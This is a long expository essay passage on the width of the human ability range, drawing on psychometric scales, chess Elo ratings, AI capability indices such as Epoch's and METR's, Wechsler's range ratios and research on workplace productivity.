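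The Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery of ability and achievement tests, report results on a version of this scale. The current edition covers ages 4 to over 90, according to the *WJ V Technical Abstract* by LaForte, Dailey and McGrew. On its W scale, one logit equals about 9.1 points and the average ten-year-old scores 500. Someone whose W score is 20 points above a question's difficulty has a 90 per cent chance of solving it, and someone 20 points below has a 10 per cent chance. Because children and adults share the scale, a psychologist can compare growth through childhood with the spread among adults in the same unit, which Wilson could not do.

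Some people treat W as a ratio scale. This is the same mistake as dividing one IQ by another, because W's reference value of 500 is also a convention.

At least one researcher has tried to find a true zero for Rasch scores. He analyzed the reading and mathematics scores of 248 Chicago schoolchildren over eight years and found that reading ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of age plus one year. That logarithm is zero at birth, so he put the absolute zero of reading there. For mathematics, the best fit used age plus two years, which put the zero a year before birth, or roughly at conception. But a logarithm is zero when the number inside it is 1, so the position of the zero depends on the unit of time. If age is measured in months, the same line puts the zero for reading eleven months before birth.

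Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, makes a more basic objection. He argues that psychologists build scales on the assumption that abilities have a quantitative structure, meaning that differences between people are amounts that one can add and compare. Whether an ability has this structure is an empirical question. We can show that length has it by laying two rods end to end, because their combined length equals the sum of their separate lengths. No one has an equivalent procedure for combining two people's reasoning ability.

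His criticism of the Rasch model is especially awkward for its supporters. The distances in a Rasch scale come from inconsistency in people's answers, such as an able person missing an easy question one time in twenty. If people were perfectly consistent, each person would solve every question below a certain difficulty and fail every question above it. The results would rank people and questions but wouldn't show how far apart they are. Removing random error should make a test a better instrument, as it does a thermometer, but removing all of it from a Rasch test would also remove the information about distances.

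Defenders can reply that the model makes predictions that could fail. It predicts, for instance, that two people's odds will differ by the same factor on easy questions as on hard ones. That is a real test, although publishers weaken it when they drop the questions that don't fit. Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish that logits are the right unit, however. Replacing θ with A = e^θ and b with D = e^b turns the formula into

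P = A / (A + D)

This is the same model in another notation. Two people one logit apart now differ by a factor of 2.7, so a one-logit gap is far longer at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

### Chess ratings

Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, use the same formula with an opponent in place of a question. A player's expected score in a game, counting a draw as half a win, is

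E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score a hundred.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion used these ratings to argue about the human range. One claimed that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and a median player was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median player and a very weak one. Carlsen's rating is near 2850, and participants put the median near 1000 and the weakest human players near 0. Carlsen's 1,850-point lead over the median player translates into odds of about 42,000 to 1, and the median player's 1,000-point lead over the weakest translates into about 316 to 1. The first ratio is about 133 times the second, which seemed to confirm the claim.

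A critic accepted the arithmetic, which makes Carlsen's lead over the median 133 times as large as the median's lead over the weakest, but denied that it measures the size of a gap. In rating points, the critic argued, Carlsen's lead is only 1.85 times as large. The median is 1000 points above the weakest, and two more steps of that size lead to a rating of 3000, which is higher than Carlsen's.

The critic preferred rating points because they add up the way people expect improvements to. If a player gains 50 points from doing puzzles and another 50 from studying openings, people would naturally say that the two together brought twice the improvement of either one. On the odds scale, each gain multiplies the player's odds by 1.33, and the two together multiply them by 1.78.

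This seems right for a diagram that places gaps side by side, and the odds have an even stranger consequence once a machine joins the comparison. Stockfish 15, a chess program released in 2022, has a rating near 3620. That is 770 points above Carlsen, or odds of about 84 to 1. The "strength" column below converts ratings into numbers whose ratios are the odds, with the weakest player at 1:

| Player | Rating | Strength |
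|---|---|---|
| Weakest human player | 0 | 1 |
| Median player | 1000 | 316 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2850 | 13 million |
| Stockfish 15 | 3620 | 1.1 billion |

Humans take up 79 per cent of the distance from the weakest player to Stockfish in rating points, but just over 1 per cent in strength. A plot of the strength column would show the weakest player, the median player and Carlsen close together at the left and Stockfish far to the right, as in Yudkowsky's diagram, which the odds were supposed to refute.

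The participant who used the odds disputed only the claim that "Einstein" is closer to the "village idiot" than the "village idiot" is to a chimpanzee, and did not deny that machines could be far above humans. Chess can't settle that claim because chimpanzees don't play it. The critic concluded that the weakest player, the median player, Carlsen and the best machine are all well separated, and chess ratings support this conclusion.

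These numbers are rough. Stockfish's rating comes from tournaments between programs, and participants in the discussion knew of no serious effort to tie such ratings to those of human players. (One participant put Stockfish's lead over Carlsen at about 600 points, although 3620 minus 2850 is 770.) The median is for people who play rated chess, not for everyone, and ratings reflect years of practice as well as talent. The 42,000 figure for Carlsen against a median player has also not been tested in actual games. It was calculated by assuming that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has 10 to 1 against C, then A has 100 to 1 against C. This assumption probably fails at the extremes, for instance with a player who moves at random or one who plays perfectly.

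Elo ratings have no true zero because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 5,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction. A player rated 0 can still have some skill, and somebody who consistently loses to that player should have a negative rating. The strength column does have a true zero, since a player with a strength of 0 would never score against anyone. But a strength of 0 corresponds to a rating of minus infinity, so no player's rating can mark the bottom of the scale.

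### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that avoids human test-takers altogether. They imagined an agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, acting in an environment that sends it observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

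Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the environments μ. π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

This scale has a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward, and it has a ceiling. But nobody can calculate a score on it, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K(μ) is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones do.

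The formula might make the human range extremely narrow. If "Einstein" does better than the "village idiot" only in environments that take at least 30 bits more to describe than a simple game, each of those environments has less than a billionth of the simple game's weight. But there are many more complex environments than simple ones, so the total difference might not be small, and there is no way to calculate it.

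The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can push an agent's score close to the maximum or the minimum. Anyone comparing people by universal intelligence therefore has to justify a choice of language first, and that choice would partly determine the width of the human range.

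### Scales built for AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the approach of Rasch and Elo to language models. It combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Few models have taken every benchmark, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore fits a curve in which a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models that share tests with each, much as Thurstone linked three-year-olds to fourteen-year-olds.

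The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. The index contains no distribution of human scores, so by itself it can't show how wide the human range is. Adding one would require a broad sample of people to take the same benchmarks. Benchmarks that include a human result usually give a single figure for experts or for a group of paid participants, which doesn't show how much individuals vary.

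METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses human working time instead. It times skilled people as they complete tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the time where it has no measurement. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β describes how steeply the chance of success declines as t increases, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so a system with a time horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

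This is the same kind of curve as Rasch's, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. Unlike Rasch's difficulties, length is measured in time, which has a true zero. The method still assumes that length is a good measure of difficulty, but copying out a phone book takes a long time and is easy.

The measured length of a task also depends on whose time METR uses. When METR compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of a software project, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Most of this gap probably reflects the maintainers' familiarity with the code rather than intelligence. But the same task can count as one hour of work or as eighteen, depending on which competent programmer does it. That is a difference of a little over four doublings, the unit in which METR usually plots time horizons. People who can't program would fall outside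 the scale, because they would never finish most of the tasks.

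## Human differences in capacities that have a true zero

Seconds, kilograms and counts have a true zero, so nobody has to extrapolate one. David Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) compared people on many such measures. Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, later devised the adult IQ test named after him.

He began with almost the same contrast as Yudkowsky's diagram. He wrote that the human range looks "well nigh limitless" when we compare the abilities of ordinary people with the mathematics of an Einstein or the poetry of a Shakespeare. He then asked how large the range was in numbers.

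### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler searched the literature for usable measurements and found about ninety data sets, the smallest with around 200 people and the largest with nearly 100,000. Many were of physical traits, such as the arm spans of 1,241 English women or the weights of brains, hearts and kidneys. Others came from tests of memory, running, tapping and threading discs on a string.

For each capacity, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the larger measurement by the smaller to get the range ratio. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th so that one freak result or copying error couldn't determine the ratio. He didn't use the standard deviation, as most psychologists would have, because he thought hardly any of his data followed a normal curve.

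The British psychologist William Stephenson picked out ten of the results in his 1936 review, also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*:

| Capacity | Range ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
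| Hard learning (a symbol-substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is usually thought. Stephenson also found the ratios strikingly small, and noticed that they grow as the capacity becomes more complex. He was less sure about another pattern, in which more ratios than chance would predict fell near 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, which are successive powers of 1.26. Wechsler had earlier proposed that no human difference exceeds 2.718, the mathematical constant e, and Stephenson suspected him of looking for perfect numbers again.

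Wechsler accepted that some people achieve enormously more than others, but he thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person. He believed that this slight surplus, a rare ability to perceive new relationships, produces a vast difference in output. Stephenson replied that this ability is among the most common human abilities, and that Wechsler was contradicting his own thesis by looking for something unique in the genius. Stephenson thought that most people with sound training and good intelligence could reach a high level in mathematics, medicine or politics.

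Wechsler's view of genius is an early version of the argument that small differences in intelligence produce large differences in results, and it has the same weakness. He had no unit for the ability to perceive new relationships, so he couldn't use his ninety data sets to show that geniuses have only a little more of it.

### Problems with the zeros

Some entries in the table use scales with no true zero. Wechsler must have calculated the ratio for body temperature from readings in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because a 4 per cent difference in absolute temperature would be about 12 degrees Celsius, which healthy people don't show. In kelvin, the ratio would be less than 1.01.

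The IQ entry also depends on a convention. Modern IQs come from ranks, but in the 1930s an IQ was normally a child's mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100, as Macmillan's *Measuring Intelligence* explains. A ten-year-old who performed like an average six-year-old had an IQ of 60, and one who performed like an average child of nearly fourteen had an IQ of 138. The second child would have 2.3 times the intelligence of the first only if every year of mental age added the same amount. On Wilson's growth scale, where children gain more in the early years, the average six-year-old is about 26 units above a newborn and the average fourteen-year-old about 30, so the ratio between the same two children would be about 1.2.

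Even when a scale has a true zero, the ratio between two people depends on what we choose to measure. The 999th neck is 1.53 times as far around as the 2nd, but if necks are roughly round, its cross-section is 2.3 times as large, because area grows with the square of the circumference. Neither ratio is the correct measure of how much necks differ.

Stephenson's main objection came from an intelligence test that some 400 students took each year in the entrance examination for University College London. He reported that the 2nd and 999th in 1,000 scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8 even among university applicants. In a wider population he expected ratios in the hundreds, because the least able would rarely finish a question in the time allowed, while the most able would get through 400 or more in two hours. He added that the difference would keep growing as the examination was made longer and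 given more questions. He wrote that everything depended on what one takes to be "units of amount".

Lengthening the test does less than he suggested. If both candidates work at a steady rate, twice the time and twice the questions would give scores of 100 and 800. The difference doubles, but the ratio is still 8. The mix of questions matters much more. If the original test had 100 extra questions, so easy that both candidates answered them all, the scores would be 150 and 500, a ratio of 3.3. If it instead had 40 fewer of the questions that both answered, the scores would be 10 and 360, a ratio of 36. A candidate who gets no answers right scores zero but may still have some intelligence. By choosing the questions, the examiners decide how far above zero the weakest candidates score.

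This objection barely affects the figures for pulse or body weight, as Stephenson recognised. He accepted Wechsler's results for the body but expected the range to be much greater for purely psychological abilities.

### The modern case for a factor of two or three

The essayist Gwern Branwen brought Wechsler's book into the LessWrong debate about the human range. Branwen argued that when researchers compare the highest and lowest of a thousand people on a scale with a true zero, the ratio between them is surprisingly often 2 or 3, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't be 10 or 100. People would therefore look almost identical on a scale that runs from viruses to hypothetical superintelligences. Branwen had not yet seen a quantitative explanation for this ratio.

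Some of the regularity is less mysterious when expressed in standard deviations. If a capacity follows a bell curve and its standard deviation is a fraction c of the average, then someone 3 SD above average exceeds someone 3 SD below by a factor of

R = (1 + 3c) / (1 − 3c)

A standard deviation of 11 per cent of the average gives a ratio of 2 between the high and low ends, and 17 per cent gives 3. At 27 per cent the ratio is 10, and at 33 per cent the low end reaches zero. We therefore need to explain why people's standard deviation on many measures is around a seventh of the average. The pattern is also not very regular, since only four of Stephenson's ten examples have ratios between 2 and 3. Five bodily measures have lower ratios, and hard learning has a higher one.

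Branwen also mentioned reaction time, digit span and vocabulary. All three can be measured on an absolute scale, and there is better data on two of them than Wechsler had.

**Reaction time.** *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. Each person pressed a mouse button as fast as possible whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, 120 times. The average was 231 milliseconds, with a standard deviation between people of 27 milliseconds. A person 3 SD slower than average would therefore take 312 milliseconds, 2.1 times as long as the 150 milliseconds of a person 3 SD faster.

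That calculation assumes a bell curve, but the slowest people in the real data were slower than a bell curve predicts. Eight people, or more than five in every 1,000, averaged over 350 milliseconds. Wechsler's cut-off at the slow end would therefore also be above 350, and the ratio would be about 2.3. The screen and mouse added roughly 18 milliseconds to everyone's time, and subtracting this from both ends raises the ratio to 2.5. The researchers had also removed 19 people with unexplained poor accuracy and 33 who responded inconsistently in a related test, which may have excluded some of the lowest performers.

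Other studies found larger differences. In a table of earlier work, Woods and colleagues list a study of 107,413 people with an average of 261 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 47, which gives a ratio of 3.4. Another study tested 900 people aged 55 and found an average of 358 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 120. Three standard deviations below that average is slightly less than zero, so the bell-curve formula doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

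Branwen gives the range of reaction times to a light across all humans as 20 to 100 milliseconds, which is too fast. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a 2024 paper, reports that averages in the literature fall between 200 and 600 milliseconds and describes anything under 100 as physiologically unreasonable. The mistake hardly affects Branwen's larger point that an electronic circuit could respond in about a trillionth of a second.

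**Digit span.** An examiner gives a string of digits, and the test-taker repeats it in the same order or backwards. *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks* describes a version of Wechsler's adult test in which the strings have 2 to 9 digits forwards and 2 to 8 backwards. Among people who can repeat the shortest string, the longest measured span can therefore be at most 4.5 times the shortest forwards, or 4 times backwards, even if their actual spans differ more.

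Branwen put the average backward span at about 4.5 digits and guessed that the standard deviation was less than one digit. The ratio would be 3 if the standard deviation were 0.75 and 5 if it were 1.

Training makes a far larger difference. People who practise memory techniques can learn to repeat hundreds of digits, dozens of times the usual span. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes the related objection that Wechsler used "capacity" as a synonym for "ability". The capacity of a car's boot is how much luggage it could hold, whereas ability is more like the number of suitcases in it now. Wechsler's ratios describe what people could do when they were tested. If everyone had trained to their limit, the ratios could be larger or smaller.

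**Vocabulary.** Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know*, collected online tests from 221,268 people. Each test showed 67 real words and 33 invented ones, and participants marked the words they knew. The researchers corrected for guessing by subtracting the share of invented words each person claimed to know. They drew the real words from a list of 61,800 lemmas, which are words without their inflections, so "display" and "displayed" count as one.

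At age 20, a person at the 5th percentile knew 27,100 lemmas and a person at the 95th knew 51,700, a ratio of 1.9. Lemmas can also be grouped into word families, each made up of a base word with its derivatives and compounds. The same percentiles knew 6,100 and 14,900 families, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio for lemmas is lower because common words have large families, and knowing many of their easy derivatives raises the low scores. The family of "man" has 325 lemmas, while that of the anatomical term "foramen" has four.

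These percentiles are much less extreme than Wechsler's, so the ratio would be larger at his percentiles. The word list also limits how high scores can go, and a 60-year-old at the 95th percentile already knew 56,400 of its 61,800 lemmas, though Brysbaert and colleagues doubted that adding rarer words would change the totals much. The test measured only whether people recognised a word. Estimates of how many words people can use themselves are less than half as large.

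Branwen treated vocabulary as evidence that humans are close together, because most people know only a small part of English, whereas a program could memorise a whole dictionary. The 2025 paper *The German Auditory and Image (GAudI) vocabulary test* gives the same range of 27,000 to 52,000 lemmas but, comparing people with one another, calls the variation "quite large".

### From card sorting to reasoning

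A narrow range in simple capacities would be strong evidence about the range of reasoning ability if those capacities were what limits reasoning, but the evidence that they are is weak. Reaction time correlates only weakly with general intelligence, according to *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*. *Cognitive and linguistic abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech* reports that backward digit span also correlates only weakly with more complex tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If reaction time barely predicts how well someone reasons, we can't infer how widely reasoning varies from a twofold spread in reaction times. Reasoning may also draw on many simple capacities, and modest differences in each could multiply into a large difference in reasoning.

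Wechsler's method also excludes some of the tasks on which people differ most, because his ratio exists only if the second-lowest person in 1,000 scores above zero. Everyone has a pulse and nearly everyone can sort cards, but some adults can't read, so a ratio for pages read per hour could be infinite. An infinite ratio doesn't prove that the range is wide, since the ratio for proving new theorems would be infinite even in a population of very similar people. Ratios from tests of reasoning are especially hard to interpret, because a test-maker can get almost any ratio by choosing the mixture of easy and hard problems.

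Wechsler's ratios rise with complexity, which gives some reason to expect a wider range for reasoning. Apart from IQ, hard learning is probably the closest thing to reasoning in Stephenson's selection, and it has the largest ratio. But one substitution test is weak evidence about how widely people differ in their ability to do physics. The cut-offs also exclude the extremes. About eight million people alive today are in the top thousandth on any given measure, and an "Einstein" is supposed to be far rarer than one in a thousand.

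The case for a narrow range is stronger when it compares people with machines in the same units. A circuit that responds in a trillionth of a second is more than a hundred billion times as fast as the average person in Rotorua, so a factor of 2 or 3 between people looks negligible. Computers can store trillions of digits, while most people can repeat only about seven. However, machines surpassed all humans in response speed and digit storage decades before any machine could hold a conversation.

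## How far people differ in skilled work

We can use output at work to check whether the two- and threefold differences that Wechsler found in simple capacities grow when a task combines several of them. Writing a scientific paper, for example, takes many simple capacities, whereas pressing a button quickly takes one. Output at work also has a true zero, since employers can count papers, sales or assembled parts.

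### Ordinary jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) pooled studies of how much individual employees produced and expressed the spread as a percentage of average output. It corrected for luck, which makes workers look more different in a one-week count than they are. It also corrected for employers rejecting or dismissing weak workers, which makes the remaining workers look more alike than the people who applied.

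After these corrections, the standard deviation was about 19 per cent of average output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales.

A bell curve doesn't suit the complex jobs. With a standard deviation of 48 per cent, nearly 2 per cent of professionals would produce less than nothing. (Some managers may achieve this, but a count of output can't go below zero.) A log-normal distribution avoids the problem. It is a distribution in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so equal steps along the curve multiply output instead of adding to it. If output is log-normal, the figures imply the following:

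| Job complexity | SD as a share of average output | Output 3 SD above the middle divided by output 3 SD below | Share of output from the top tenth of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 3.1 | 14% |
| Medium | 32% | 6.5 | 17% |
| High | 48% | 15 | 20% |

The ratios for simple jobs are fairly close to Wechsler's, and the ratios rise with complexity, as his did. The third column is an extrapolation, because its values depend on the shape of the curve far from the average.

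Even the smaller differences matter to employers. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) called the variation in output in most jobs very large, because a professional one standard deviation above average produces 48 per cent more than an average colleague.

### Papers, citations and companies

The differences are much larger in research. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, counted the publications of scientists in large laboratories. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) reports that some of them published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that publication rates were roughly log-normal. Shockley noted that people differ far less in simpler acts, such as running a mile or speaking quickly.

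One of his data sets came from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968), Zener reports 258 papers by 161 men in four years, or 1.6 papers each. More than a third of the men published nothing, and a small fraction wrote most of the papers. These numbers partly reflect the choice to count papers, since some of the men with none may have been doing secret work or building equipment that others wrote about.

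Other kinds of success are at least as unequal. According to *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the top tenth of people account for between a third and almost all of the total in measures such as income, media sales, start-up profits and citations. If output is log-normal, even a share of one third implies that someone 3 SD above the middle produces about 160 times as much as someone 3 SD below it. The most extreme example in the review is a sample of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which about 1 per cent of founders held 80 per cent of the equity. On average, each of them held about 400 times as much as each of the other founders.

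The review also found much smaller differences in many regular jobs. Daniel (2021) cautions that there is little direct evidence on whether a few people in these jobs produce a disproportionate share of the output.

In 2012, management researchers made a broader claim, based on data from more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that a power law fits individual performance better than the bell curve that personnel psychologists had usually assumed. Under a power law, doubling the output always divides the number of people who reach it by the same factor. If 1,000 scientists write at least 10 papers and 250 write at least 20, then about 62 write at least 40 and about 16 write at least 80. Under a log-normal distribution, that factor grows with each doubling, so extreme performers are rarer.

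But fitting better than a bell curve shows little, because almost any lopsided curve would do so on data like these. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with many steps, notes that people often propose power laws without comparing them carefully with log-normal distributions, which sometimes fit better. Zener (1970) had already found that older data on scientific authors depart from a power law among the most prolific.

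Critics also objected to the measures. Counting award nominations puts most actors at zero, however evenly acting ability is spread. A follow-up in 2017 compared several curves on 229 samples, which included grocery checkers and bank tellers as well as film directors. In about three quarters of the samples, the best fit was a curve whose upper tail falls off exponentially, so extreme performers are much rarer than under a power law. Output is therefore lopsided in many fields, but the evidence that it generally follows a power law is weak.

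### The "ten times" programmer

The belief that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others comes in large part from an experiment that Harold Sackman and two colleagues published in 1968. They wanted to compare typing at a terminal with handing in jobs for the computer to run later. Twelve experienced programmers wrote one program to solve algebra problems and another to find a way through a maze. The differences between individuals were more striking than the difference between the two methods. The slowest programmer took about 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the algebra program.

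Later critics pointed out that the 28-fold gap mixes results from the two methods, and from people writing in high-level languages and people writing instructions close to machine code. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences in tools. A single debugging session is also a noisy measure, since one obscure mistake can hold up an able programmer for a week.

Even without these problems, the ratio between the best and worst of twelve people is hard to interpret. If debugging times are log-normal, we would expect a 28-fold gap between the slowest and fastest of twelve when a programmer slower than three quarters of the others takes about 4 times as long as one faster than three quarters. The same spread would give a ratio of about 460 between people 3 SD on either side of the median. All three ratios describe the same programmers, so a figure like "ten times" means little unless we know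 which people are being compared.

*How much does performance differ between people?* repeats the claim that some software engineers produce ten times as much as others, but advises readers to choose the population and the measure carefully. AI Impacts used the tenfold figure as evidence for a wide human range and noted that people dispute it. Programmers probably differ several-fold on the same task, but the 1968 experiment can't give a precise ratio for the profession.

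### When abilities multiply

Shockley suggested that publishing a paper is like clearing a series of hurdles. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and persisting with the changes that the journal asks for. A scientist's rate of publication is then proportional to the product of eight probabilities:

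rate ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of the eight hurdles publishes about 26 times as many papers as the average person (1.5⁸). Someone who is hopeless at even one publishes almost nothing, whatever their other talents. *Leaky Pipelines* connects this to the O-ring theory in economics, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

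The model could reconcile Wechsler's narrow ranges with Shockley's wide one. Suppose output is the product of five factors, and the high end of the human range is twice the low end in each. Someone at the high end of all five would produce 2⁵, or 32, times as much as someone at the low end of all five. With threefold differences, the ratio would be 3⁵, or 243.

Such people would be very rare if the factors were independent. If the high end means the top thousandth, the chance of being there on all five is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. A commenter on the ecologist's post calculated that only 0.39 per cent of researchers would be even above average at all eight hurdles.

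The ratio for total output should compare people who are as unusual in output as the people compared on each factor are in that factor. The logarithms of independent factors add up, so the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of factors. Five twofold factors therefore give a ratio of 2^√5, or about 4.7, and five threefold factors give about 12. A fiftyfold difference would need about thirteen independent threefold factors, or thirty-two twofold ones.

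But mental abilities are positively correlated, as the g factor shows, so high values occur together more often. If the logarithms of the five factors had correlations of 0.3 with one another, the ratios would rise from 4.7 to about 10 and from 12 to about 38. A few correlated abilities, each with a fairly narrow range, could therefore produce much of the inequality in research.

But unequal output doesn't show that each ability has a narrow range. Zener explained the Los Alamos data with only three factors, because he let each one vary evenly from zero to a maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, and their product averages one eighth of its maximum. Since the men averaged 1.6 papers, the most productive man should have about 13. In this model, about 37 per cent of the men should also have an expected output of less than half a paper, which is close to the share who published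 nothing.

Zener, who had told students for years that research requires curiosity, the ability to learn and intellectual vigour, was pleased to find three factors, but the data don't establish what the factors are or how many there are. Three abilities that vary enormously could produce much the same distribution of papers as a dozen that vary threefold, and so could a single ability with a huge range. The multiplicative model can reconcile Shockley's data with narrow ranges of ability, but the data aren't evidence that the ranges are narrow.

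### When a problem is either solved or not

A small difference in ability can also have a large effect when a task gives no credit for partial success. In the Rasch model, a person's chance of solving a problem depends on the difference between their ability and the problem's difficulty, measured in logits. Suppose one mathematician is two logits more able than another. On a problem three logits below the weaker mathematician's ability, the weaker one has a 95 per cent chance of success and the stronger one 99 per cent, so the stronger one solves only about 4 per cent more of such problems. On a problem five logits above the weaker one's ability, the chances are 0.7 and 4.7 per cent, so the stronger one solves about 7 times as many. If a discovery requires solving three of these hard problems in a row, the stronger mathematician is about 350 times as likely to make it.

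Whether a difference of two logits is "small" depends on the unit, as with the two notations for Einstein's output. The example shows only that the same two people can look nearly equal or hundreds of times apart, depending on which problems they attempt.

The Putnam competition is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Entrants have six hours for twelve problems, each marked out of 10, and graders give little credit for incomplete solutions. In the year that AI Impacts cited, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. The ratio between these scores is infinite, but many of those who scored nothing would do well on an ordinary calculus examination. Even the easiest problem was too hard for them to solve in the time, so their zeros reflect the difficulty of the examination as well as their ability.

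In research, this threshold is unusual because it rises as the ablest people solve the easier problems. This doesn't happen in work such as carrying water, where a weak person still delivers some water and the amount doesn't depend on how strong everyone else is.

Someone who solves a problem that others couldn't may also have different tools rather than more ability. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that people at MIT and Princeton brought him integrals they couldn't solve. He had taught himself a method that universities seldom taught, differentiating under the integral sign. His colleagues had already tried the standard methods, so they brought him the integrals on which an unusual method was most likely to help. Feynman credited his great reputation for integrals to having a different box of tools.

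### How much of the difference is intelligence

Tests of general mental ability, which measure roughly what the g factor summarises, predict performance at work. Schmidt and Hunter put the average correlation at 0.51, using a database of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation rises with the complexity of the job, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had over-corrected for the limited range of people in such studies, and revised the average down to 0.31.

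If the correlation of 0.58 applies to the logarithm of output, a rough calculation from the fifteenfold range in complex jobs implies that people 3 SD above average in mental ability would typically produce about 4.9 times as much as people 3 SD below. With a correlation of 0.31, they would produce about 2.3 times as much. These figures are only illustrations, because most of the studies used supervisors' ratings instead of counts, and hardly anyone 3 SD below average becomes a manager. Still, they suggest that mental ability, as tests measure it, explains only part of the range in output.

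Differences in training may explain the rest. A programmer who has solved mazes before will finish the maze program sooner, and the regular maintainers of a software project worked much faster than METR's contractors. But time spent learning or practising predicts performance only weakly. In Schmidt and Hunter's table, job performance has a correlation of 0.18 with years of job experience and 0.10 with years of education, compared with 0.48 for tests of job knowledge.

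These studies understate the effect of training, because years are a poor measure of what someone learned and the people studied had already had enough training to do the job. Training would have mattered far more if the studies had included people with none, since even a very intelligent person can't fly a plane without training. Job knowledge also depends partly on mental ability, because able people learn faster. The two correlate at 0.48, so separating talent from training statistically is somewhat artificial.

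Character also matters. Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of 0.31 between conscientiousness and performance, and say that conscientiousness is unrelated to mental ability. At least two of Shockley's eight hurdles, submitting the paper and persisting with changes, depend more on coping with rejection than on reasoning. In its case for a wide range, AI Impacts acknowledged that it was unclear how much of the large differences in output came from general ability rather than from learning, non-cognitive skills or a mixture of separate mental skills.

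The choice of whom to measure could bias the results in either direction. AI Impacts pointed out that people who work in a field are usually better at it than average, so the whole population should vary more than the members of a profession. This is plausible for the low end, since most people have never published a paper. But selection can also exaggerate how lopsided a distribution is. For example, most people in the top 1% of a bell curve are just above the cut-off and a few are far above it, even though the full curve is symmetric.

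Luck and rewards can make people's results differ far more than their abilities do. If twelve equally able scientists each try a different approach and only one approach works, one of them gets the discovery and the others get nothing. A physicist who reaches a result two weeks before a rival may receive all the credit, although physics would have advanced at nearly the same pace if either one had been missing. Spectators prefer to watch the best tennis player, so a slight advantage on court can bring a much larger audience and income.

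Early success also brings money, students and collaborators, which lead to more success. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. Shockley observed that the best researcher earns perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than average while producing ten times as much, and he concluded that laboratories should pay more to attract such people. Following his advice would strengthen the Matthew effect, because a well-equipped laboratory makes these researchers even more productive. A count of their papers also includes the work of everyone who helped.

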